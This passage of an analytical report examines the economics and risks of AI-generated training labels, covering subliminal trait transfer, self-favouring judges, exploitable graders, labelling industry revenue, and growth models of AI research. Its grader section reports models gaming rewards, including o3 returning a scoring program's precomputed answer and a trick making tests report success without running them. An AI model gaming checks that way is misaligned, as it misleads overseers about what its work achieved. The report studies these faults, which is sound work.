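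The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*) found it when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a much smaller model. The prompt also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named wolves 50% of the time when its prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but 13% of the time without them. The untrained model named wolves 9% of the time.

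Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait would survive a chain of models. They trained a teacher to love owls, then trained ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the base model trained on numbers generated by the model before it. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the standard instructions, the tenth student never mentioned owls, but its internal activity had still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers.

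These experiments used small models and mostly harmless preferences, although Cloud and colleagues also passed on a tendency to behave badly. The shared base matters because a developer whose model labels data for its own successor may well start both from the same base model. The successor could then inherit a trait that no one thought to test for. Using a teacher from another model family reduces the risk when the student learns from finished text, but that teacher may be worse at the task.

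### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that judges answers may also favour its own. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude's answers won about 25% more often when Claude judged them. They had too little data to be sure this was bias. Later studies, reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), found that model judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

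A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a test that uses questions the judge got wrong. The test compares how often the judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses a wrong answer from an equally capable model. If the rates are 40% and 35%, the five-point difference counts as self-preference and the other 35 points as ordinary misjudgement.

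Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written answers, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Without labels showing who had made each selection, the judges no longer favored their own. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

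Hiding the author's name is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough for written answers, because a judge can favour a familiar style. A successor trained on those judgements would move towards the judge's habits, and this would count as progress on a test that used the same judge. Using judges from another family, as Reflection did for its office tasks, adds little delay.

### Graders that a model can fool

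In reinforcement learning, even a very small error in the grader can do a lot of harm, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a developer keeps only the attempts that the grader rewards and trains the next version to imitate them. Honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. One attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that the grader always rewards, such as making the tests report success without running them. The grader is then wrong about only 0.1% of attempts, which would be an excellent error rate for ordinary labels. If honest attempts do not improve in the meantime, the trick spreads like this:

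| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 91% |

The trick takes over because it succeeds ten times as often as an honest attempt. It would spread even faster on harder tasks, where honest attempts rarely succeed. Random grading mistakes do much less harm because a model cannot learn to cause them.

In June 2025, METR, a group that tests AI models, measured how often OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring of its tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%. In one run, it was meant to write a faster program but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it exploited the scoring in 8 of 1,087 runs. METR thought o3 did this more often on the research tasks because it could see the scoring program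 in them.

These tests used a finished model, so they measure the habit but not how training produced it. Models have since become better at avoiding such tricks, but people who build training environments told Barber and Denain that preventing them was still a top concern. Of the faults in this section, this one most clearly slows research, because someone has to find each trick and repair the grader, and the next model may find another.

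### Crowd workers who use models

Developers can catch many of these faults by comparing machine labels with human ones, provided that people wrote the human labels themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to write summaries. Using keystroke records and a classifier that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

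The researchers warn that the figure may not apply to other tasks. A chatbot saves a lot of effort in writing a summary, but much less in choosing between two categories. Still, the workers had a financial reason to use a chatbot, and chatbots have become better and more common since 2023.

If workers copy a model's labels, their agreement with that model is not evidence that it is right. Copying can also weaken the remedy for model collapse, because a developer who collects fresh "human" data may be adding more machine-written text. Checking how people work takes time and money, so reliable human labels cost more than the advertised price of a task.

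### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

Xia and colleagues used a sample of human labels to correct a training objective. The same kind of subtraction can correct a simple statistic, such as the share of reviews that are positive, if people label a small random sample. Statisticians call one version of this method prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a company has a model label a million reviews, and the model marks 62% of them as positive. People then label 1,000 of the reviews, chosen at random, without seeing the model's answers. The model wrongly marked 70 of these as positive and 20 as negative. It overstated the positive share by (70 − 20) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 57%.

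The margin of error depends on how much the model and the people disagree. Each review scores +1 if the model wrongly marked it positive, −1 if it wrongly marked it negative, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.0875 / 1,000), or about 1.8 points. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the margin would be about 3.1 points. Without the model, the company would need about 2,800 human labels to get the same margin as the corrected estimate, so the model's labels save almost two thirds of the human labeling even though they are biased.

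The sample has to be random, because people who check only the reviews on which the model was unsure will miss its confident mistakes. A random sample can still contain too few rare cases. If one review in 1,000 is in Welsh, the sample will probably include two at most, so the company should sample Welsh reviews separately. The correction fixes the total but does not identify which of the million labels are wrong, so a developer who trains on them still has to correct the training objective.

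The method also fails if the human labels are not independent of the model. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 labels, spread evenly, came from workers who had copied the same model's answers. The company would see 42 and 12 mistakes instead of 70 and 20. It would subtract only 3 points and report 59%, with a margin of 1.4 points that excludes the right answer of 57%. Using only the 600 labels that people had made themselves would widen the margin to about 2.4 points, but the estimate would be centred on the right number.

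## Spending and employment: what developers still pay people for

Developers are spending more on human work, although much of the money goes to different companies and workers than it did a few years ago. If models could supply every label that developers need, this spending would have fallen by now.

### Revenue at Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits professionals to write and judge training data. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, a US news site. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Mercor's revenue was $167 million, equivalent to $2 billion a year and nearly twice its monthly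 average from January to May.

About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. That is roughly consistent with two thirds of June's revenue, which comes to $3.7 million a day.

In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive says its network has more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). If only 30,000 work at a time, that is fewer than one in a hundred, so the size of the network is a poor guide to employment. Mercor also spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so even a company that sells human judgement relies heavily on models. However,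 those salaries presumably exclude the much larger sums it pays contractors.

Scale AI, an older company that once dominated the business, has done less well. According to Forbes, it earned $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025, although it had expected to reach $2 billion. Forbes also reports that Scale has shifted investment from labelling to building AI applications for large companies and government agencies. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the applications business should overtake the data business within 18 months. By mid-2026, Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees, and in December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that prepares data for leading AI developers (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

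Scale's 2025 layoffs are weak evidence that models have replaced annotators. That year Meta bought nearly half of the company and hired its founder, and several clients that compete with Meta then paused their work with Scale. About a month later, Scale cut 14% of its workforce. Those clients may have bought their labels elsewhere.

Surge AI is another large supplier, but its revenue and headcount for 2026 do not appear to be public. Investors seem to like the business model. Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that a similar Chinese company reached a $1 billion valuation with only $30 million in orders, about 33 times the value of those orders. Mercor's valuation was ten times its annualised June revenue.

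The blog post *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, estimates that developers together pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year. The post gives no breakdown, but the figure is plausible given Mercor's $2 billion and Scale's $1 billion.

### Do labels cost more than computing?

One widely discussed estimate suggests that human labels have become the main cost of training a model. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenue of labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs that produced leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

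Zhu and Kang also worked through two smaller cases: MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries. They assumed that each training example would cost about $100 for a person to produce. The last row, calculated from their figures, gives the price at which labels and computing would cost the same.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
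|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 140,000 | 600 |
| Cost at $100 each | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Computing for training | $500,000 | $360 |
| Labels as a multiple of computing | 28 | 167 |
| Price per example at which the two are equal | $3.57 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang point out that even if the prices they used were ten times too high, labels would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as computing. But the $14 million is what MiniMax would have paid people, and another model may have produced some or all of the labels. GPT-5.2 Pro, the expensive model in the restaurant-review example, costs 36 cents a label, compared with $100 for a person. At that price, 140,000 labels would have cost about $50,000, a tenth of MiniMax-M1's computing cost. Reasoning problems take longer to label than restaurant reviews, so the real price would be higher, but it would have to rise tenfold before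 the labels cost as much as the computing.

The industry-wide ratio of 3.1 also compares labelling companies' revenue from all their customers with the computing for only a selection of models. A company that bought labels to train any other model raised the ratio, because the computing for that model wasn't counted.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the growth in labelling costs largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But $100 million is small beside Scale's $870 million, so Mercor can't have raised the total nearly 88-fold. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which gives a tiny, fast-growing company as much weight as a large one.

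#### Adding the cost of research

The largest omission is the computing that developers use for research. Before a final run, they test ideas on smaller models, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Zhu and Kang state that they leave this out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much it matters at three companies:

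| Company | Spending on research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If these shares are typical, Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 falls to between 0.3 and 0.7. Human labels would then have cost 30% to 70% as much as research computing in 2024, making them a large expense but not the largest. The $14 million that Zhu and Kang assumed for MiniMax-M1's labels was a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research computing for the year, although MiniMax was also developing other models that needed their own data.

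Company accounts provide a separate check because they give an upper limit on data purchases, though they don't show the purchases themselves. Epoch AI separated computing from other expenses at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two.

| Company | Research computing | Everything except computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
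| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $134 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $120 million |

The last column includes salaries, offices and marketing as well as data. Even if these companies had spent all of that money on human labels, the labels would have cost less than research computing. Salaries alone cost $48 million at MiniMax and $72 million at Z.ai, so actual spending on labels must be much lower than the column shows.

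The two Chinese companies may need fewer human labels than the leaders because they can learn from the leaders' models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. At Zhu and Kang's figure of $100 per example, that many human examples would have cost more than $1.3 billion.

Their estimate is more plausible for a small team that uses a known method and an existing model. Such a team does little research and needs little computing. The computing for SkyRL-SQL, for instance, cost less than an hour of some lawyers' time. If the team has to pay experts for its examples, those payments may well be its main expense.

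### The price of a training task

In January 2026, Barber and Denain reported more recent prices for training environments, based on input from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task could occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website for a model to practise on cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of the messaging program Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost.

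Developers pay for exclusivity as well as labour. Two founders independently said that a developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task or environment as for access that rivals can also buy. The human work is the same in both cases, so developers pay the extra to keep an advantage.

Training on a task often costs more than buying it. Mechanize, which builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. At usual prices, the task's price is 8% to 45% of the combined cost.

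Faulty tasks waste computing, which helps to explain why developers pay people to write or check tasks that a model could write for almost nothing. Suppose that training on each task uses $2,400 of computing, and that the developer notices faults only afterward. If tasks cost $2,000 each and 5% are faulty, each sound task costs $4,400 / 0.95, or about $4,630. If a model writes tasks for free but half are faulty, each sound task costs $2,400 / 0.5, or $4,800. Developers are working on better automatic checks, which would change this, but a cheap task has to be nearly as reliable as an expensive one before it saves much money.

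The people Barber and Denain spoke to said quality control was the main constraint on growth. One founder said finding experts was not that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher at a smaller AI company worried about motivating contractors and making sure they weren't just using language models, a practice Veselovsky and colleagues had found among crowd workers in 2023. Another founder's company could have sold more tasks if it had been able to make more to the required standard.

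Developers still spend far less in total on environments than on computing. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026. On those figures, environments would cost about 5% as much as computing.

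That comparison exaggerates the difference, since OpenAI is the larger company. Anthropic's research computing cost $4.1 billion in 2025, and $1 billion is about a quarter of that. If Anthropic's computing budget doubled in 2026, as OpenAI's was expected to, $1 billion would be about an eighth of it. Developers also still pay people to write example answers and compare responses, so environments are only part of what they buy from people. Some of the $1 billion would pay for software, which models increasingly write.

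### Where routine labelling has disappeared

Workers who draw boxes on photographs have had a very different few years from the companies that recruit lawyers. *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (母, 2026), a September 2026 news report whose title means that being able to click a mouse is no longer enough, describes labelling firms in the eastern Chinese province of Jiangsu. Sun Chao, who runs one of them, said automatic labelling could replace about 85% of human work in mature fields such as driver assistance and factory inspection. This is one executive's estimate, but it is close to the 80% time saving the report gives for image labelling, where annotators who used to spend five minutes on an image now spend one minute correcting a model's labels.

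Sun said net profit margins on ordinary labelling were 3% to 5%. Another firm in the same city, founded in 2025, had more than 100 staff and took in over a million yuan a month at its peak (about $150,000 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar). It now has just over 20 full-time staff and takes in a little over 100,000 yuan a month. A manager in Nanjing who entered the business in 2016 said labels used to sell for tens of yuan each, but few now sell for more than 10.

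Automation is only one reason for this decline. Much of the work has moved to smaller cities with lower wages and rents, and some of it to students and to mothers working from home. Orders lost by one firm may have gone to another, so the collapse of a single company is a poor measure of how much work has disappeared.

The same firms say they can't find enough people for harder work. A medical annotator has to know anatomy, and one who labels robot data may need a master's degree and an understanding of how robots move. The Nanjing manager described a project to label engineering drawings at 100 yuan a label, work that no one without training could do. Monthly pay in the industry now ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $300 to $7,400).

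Sun expects models to do 80% of general labelling and specialists to do the rest. If that division holds, demand for specialists depends on how much labelling there is. Suppose a developer pays people $100 to label data for a project, and automation removes $85 of that work. To keep paying people $100 at the same rates, the developer would need nearly seven times as much labelling. The Jiangsu firms don't appear to have seen growth near that scale, at least in driver assistance.

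### What professionals write and judge

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who had moved from journalism into content marketing and then lost that work to ChatGPT. Katya followed an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up to Mercor's website, but closed the page because it looked like a scam. A few weeks later, still out of work, Katya accepted an invitation to apply to Mercor. One of the company's AI models conducted the interview. Katya then joined several hundred people on a project for a client whom the managers didn't name.

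1. The worker wrote a question that someone might ask a chatbot.
2. The worker wrote an ideal answer.
3. The worker listed in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal, and passed everything on to other workers for review.

The list of criteria is the most reusable part, because it can be used to grade work that no program can test, such as advertising copy. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write such lists.

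Each of Katya's tasks took several hours. Four hours at the advertised $45 an hour comes to $180. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, so four hours of such a lawyer's time could cost $1,600. Wages therefore roughly account for the range of $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain found.

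High hourly pay doesn't mean a high income. Katya had been on a project for two days when it stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. Katya had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. The next offer, to assess chatbots' conversations with real users, arrived on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the start of training. A job advertised at $400 an hour may also come with few hours and no guarantee of more.

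Spending and employment can move in opposite directions. Basic annotators in Jiangsu earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, or about $3 an hour for full-time work. If developers replaced every 100 hours of this work with one hour from a lawyer paid $400 an hour, their spending on people would rise by a third while the hours worked fell by 99%.

### Why spending has risen

Cheap labels may have made expensive ones more valuable. Once a driving model can recognise almost everything on an ordinary street, it becomes worth paying someone to label the rare accidents that keep the car from driving itself. In a blog post, willdepue makes this argument about jobs, saying that a dataset that improves a system by one percentage point may be worth little when the system does half of a job, but could be worth an enormous amount if it takes the system from 99% of the job to all of it.

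People may also be moving to work that models can't yet do. In the Segment Anything projects, people went from outlining objects to checking masks and then to fitting 3D shapes. The same shift happens faster in reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain report that a developer may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so people who write tasks have to keep writing new ones. Spending then stays high as long as people can write tasks that models can't yet do.

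These two explanations are hard to tell apart while models are improving, because spending on experts should rise under both. Once models have nearly mastered a field, spending there should hold steady or rise if the last few difficult cases become more valuable, but fall if people only move on to other work. The Jiangsu firms' experience with driver assistance fits the second explanation better, although self-driving developers may be doing the most difficult labelling themselves, so those firms would not see it.

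Developers may also still be paying people because they signed contracts before models became good enough to do the work, in which case spending may soon fall. This explanation looks weaker, because contracts for environments are usually quarterly and Katya's project ended without warning. Mercor's revenue also rose fastest late in the first half of 2026, after machine labels had been cheap for years. However, developers might be slow to trust machine labels for difficult work, and a company with plenty of investors' money has little reason to look for savings.

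People moving to harder work seems to best explain whom developers still pay, and the rising value of that work is a likely reason for how much they spend. There is little evidence so far that spending simply hasn't caught up with automation.

### How long people will be needed

In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that human data will stay valuable until very late because developers have used up most of the useful public text. Much of the useful information that remains is in private files or in people's heads, including how particular companies do particular jobs. On this view, models are better at programming than at accounting or law mainly because they have had more programming data. willdepue expects that by the time developers no longer need data from people, AI will have overtaken most other businesses too, and predicts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year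 on data by 2030. To reach that from $7 billion, spending would have to nearly double every year for four years.

Foody likewise expects demand for specialised knowledge to grow as models improve, though Mercor makes its living from that demand. Mercor's forecasts to investors are more mixed. They have its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rising from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive a smaller share of each dollar. Mercor also expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Their spending could still grow in that case, but only if Mercor's total revenue rose above about $7.6 billion. (It expects to end 2026 at an annualised $2.8 billion, and 91% of that is $2.55 billion.)

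Readers of the two blog posts raised several objections. One noted that a fruit fly learns to avoid an odour after a single shock, so today's models may need so much data because of their design, and a better design would need fewer examples from people. Another suggested that models could learn on the job inside a customer's company, where the data would never reach the developer, and doubted that companies would sell the knowledge that gives them an advantage. A commenter on Zhu and Kang's post argued that rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, which reduces what anyone should pay for the original data.

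willdepue's reply to the first objection, made in advance, is that no learning method can recover facts that nobody has recorded. This is right about a company's private procedures, but less convincing for general skills. A model doesn't need a lawyer to write down every contract if it can practise on a few and reliably tell which attempts are good. Much depends on how soon models can write their own difficult tasks and trustworthy graders, and the K2 team's trouble with graders that passed everything suggests that people are still useful there.

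### Work that doesn't appear in suppliers' revenue

Developers also have their own employees label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes a 6,500-person division where Meta had drafted elite engineers to do this work. If a tenth of the division labeled data full time at a cost of $300,000 each, Meta would spend about $200 million a year on labels without paying an outside supplier. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing substantially more of this work in-house. Suppliers' revenue could therefore fall even if developers spent as much on human labeling as before.

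Spending can also rise without more human work. Mercor, Surge and other companies that started out selling human labels now also sell environments, and models write some of the software and tasks in them. A developer's payment to Mercor may therefore cover a large bill for running models as well as the work of lawyers and programmers.

Most of the human work that goes into a language model has never been recorded as an expense. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 models from scratch. Even at very low wages, the estimate was between 10 and 1,000 times the cost of training the models. No one would have paid that much, just as no one would have paid for the 2,100 years of work in SAM's masks. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers should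 compensate the people whose writing they train on.

How much a developer spends on data doesn't show whether its research had to wait for that data. A developer could spend $1 billion on tasks and lose no time if suppliers delivered each batch while the previous model was still training, while another might spend very little because nobody could supply what it needed. Robotics may be closer to the second case. An engineer at a Jiangsu robot company told reporters that few people can label the data a robot hand needs to feel whether a bottle cap is tight, and that the shortage was slowing training to some extent. A university dean in the province cited estimates that a capable robot would need around ten million hours of high-quality data, while recordings from real robots total a few hundred thousand hours worldwide.

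## Growth models and forecasts: how much cheaper labels can speed up research

Economists and forecasters have tried to model how speeding up one part of a research effort affects the whole. Few of their models treat labels separately, so applying them to labelling takes extra arithmetic and assumptions.

### Speeding up one step

Suppose labelling takes a fraction f of a project's time, models make it k times as fast, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

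S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If labelling takes 20% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the speedup is 1 / (0.8 + 0.02) = 1.22, so a project that took 100 days now takes 82. Instant labels would cut it to 80 days, a speedup of 1.25, which is the most that faster labelling can achieve. Faster labelling alone can double a project's pace only if labelling takes up at least half of its time.

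The fraction f should include only the time when other work waits for labels. That time may be close to zero even if annotators work many hours. Checking the machine labels also reduces the gain. If people need four days to check them, the 100-day project takes 86 days and the speed-up falls to 1.16.

A second tenfold speed-up in labelling saves less than two days, because after the first, labelling takes only 2 of the 82 days.

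### Two ways round the limit

The formula assumes that researchers carry out the same projects as before, but cheap labels also allow projects that nobody would otherwise have started. If hand labelling would fill 99% of a project's time and a model labels a thousand times as fast as people, the formula gives a speed-up of 91. But if no one would have done the work by hand, as with SAM's billion masks, the field has gained a new project rather than a 91-fold speed-up.

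Automatic grading may be the most important example, because the training of reasoning models depends on it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is some indirect evidence that automatic grading made a productive kind of training possible, but developers also changed other things, so we can't tell how much of the speedup came from grading.

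Better labels might also speed up research again with each generation of models, if they produce a model that helps with the rest of research, such as writing code and choosing experiments. Saving time on labels can't keep adding gains for long, as the second tenfold speed-up showed. If each generation made research 5% faster than the last, ten generations would make it 63% faster. If the first gain were 5% and each later gain were half as large as the one before, the total would never pass about 10%.

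### Substitutes and complements

When labels become cheaper, a research team might train a smaller model on more data, or spend fewer hours designing methods that need little data. Economists measure how readily a team substitutes one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a team that minimises its costs uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. Inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

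A simple production function shows why this matters. Let D be labelled data, C computing and L research labour, with weights a, b and c. Research output is then

R = (aD^ρ + bC^ρ + cL^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose a developer spends 10% of its research budget on labels, and labels become ten times cheaper. If it keeps the same budget and divides it in the best way, the results are:

| Elasticity σ | Gain in research output | Gain if labels were free | Share of budget then spent on the cheaper labels |
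|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.10 times | 1.11 times | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 times | 1.23 times | 3% |
| 1 | 1.26 times | no limit | 10% |
| 2 | 1.90 times | no limit | 53% |

If the developer must use labels and other inputs in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies to money instead of time, so the share of the budget spent on other inputs limits the gain from cheaper labels. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the developer nearly doubles its output, but only by putting more than half of its budget into labels.

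The 10% is an assumption, since developers don't publish the real share. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found few estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and they ask the companies to publish more. Without a record of how that spending responds to prices, it is hard to tell which row of the table is closest to reality.

### Does computing hold research back?

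Economists have slightly better data on computing and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected wages, staff numbers and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to staff over that period, and they estimated σ from how strongly the companies shifted towards computing.

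Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. If so, a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. But experiments need more computing as the leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the size of a leading model, instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

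It isn't clear which estimate to believe. Based on a press report about OpenAI, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI suggests that research computing was more than nine times training computing. The two sources may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't distort the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

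Forecasts of runaway progress depend heavily on whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. If labour and computing are substitutes, research could accelerate without limit as long as the returns to research are high enough. They cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who considered such returns possible based on imperfect and mixed evidence. If labour and computing are complements, runaway progress requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could have started it on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

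Better algorithms may also be more useful with more computing, so a company with few chips would gain less from the same ideas. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that better pre-training algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for leading ones.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, may soon provide a test of whether computing power or human labelling limits its pace more. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot could still buy human labels without those chips, so if the forecast is right, computing power is the tighter limit. However, people close to a company may exaggerate the harm from a rule they oppose.

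Machine labelling also uses the same chips as experiments. Beam's reinforcement learning took about seven million processor-hours, which Reflection could have used for other work. When a model replaces an annotator, the developer needs less labour but more computing, so machine labels help least where chips are the scarcest input.

The largest developers have avoided a severe shortage partly by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's total at the end of that year. At those growth rates, their share would reach about 80% within five years, and after that their computing power could hardly grow faster than the supply of chips.

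### When the loop accelerates

A better model can produce better labels, which train a better model. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on its strength, which Cunningham and colleagues measure with elasticities. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. If a 1% rise in efficiency increases the yearly improvement in efficiency by more than 1%, progress accelerates even without extra staff or chips. If the increase is exactly 1%, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. If it is less than 1%, the percentage rate falls unless developers keep adding staff and chips.

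The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If 1% better algorithms make labels 0.5% better, and 1% better labels increase the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.4%, the label loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is far too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own. But the strengths of separate loops add up. If models' help with coding and experiments contributes 0.9, labels raise the total to 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

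A loop can also weaken with use. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which end when the improved part reaches a natural ceiling or some other part limits progress. Label accuracy can't exceed 100%. If a tenth of a set's labels are flipped at random, correcting them all makes the set only 1.56 times as valuable, by the formula for noisy labels. Song and colleagues saw a similar loop fade within two or three rounds when models checked their own answers. To keep the loop going, a developer has to label new and harder material.

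#### The case for acceleration

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought make a case for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do the research keep improving AI software even without more chips. Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AI researchers can grow as software improves, because a developer that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many of them on the same chips. The explosion then depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles efficiency before good ideas become too hard to find.

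Past growth rates give a rough answer. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, while research inputs also roughly tripled. Each doubling of research inputs therefore went with about one doubling of efficiency, which is right at the threshold. A small error in either rate would change the conclusion.

How much labels contribute to algorithmic progress depends on where that progress comes from. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If Millidge is right, cheaper labels could speed up the main source of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training data gives a one-time boost, but that developers could increasingly automate the data used after pre-training. Other researchers they cite find that most algorithmic progress lets developers manage with less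 data, in which case cheaper labels matter less. Ege Erdil is an author of a Mechanize essay that also stresses the need for good data. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has a financial interest in that view.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work that models can already do, from greater capability, which lets models take over tasks that only people could do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks left for people limit how much efficiency alone can speed up research. In labeling, cheaper outlines of ordinary objects are an efficiency gain. A model that could label engineering drawings as well as a specialist would be a capability gain, and would speed up research more once outlines are nearly free. The paper leaves out shortages of computing power.

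#### Has research reached the threshold?

People still do much of the research at AI companies, so Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how much today's models would have to help for an acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

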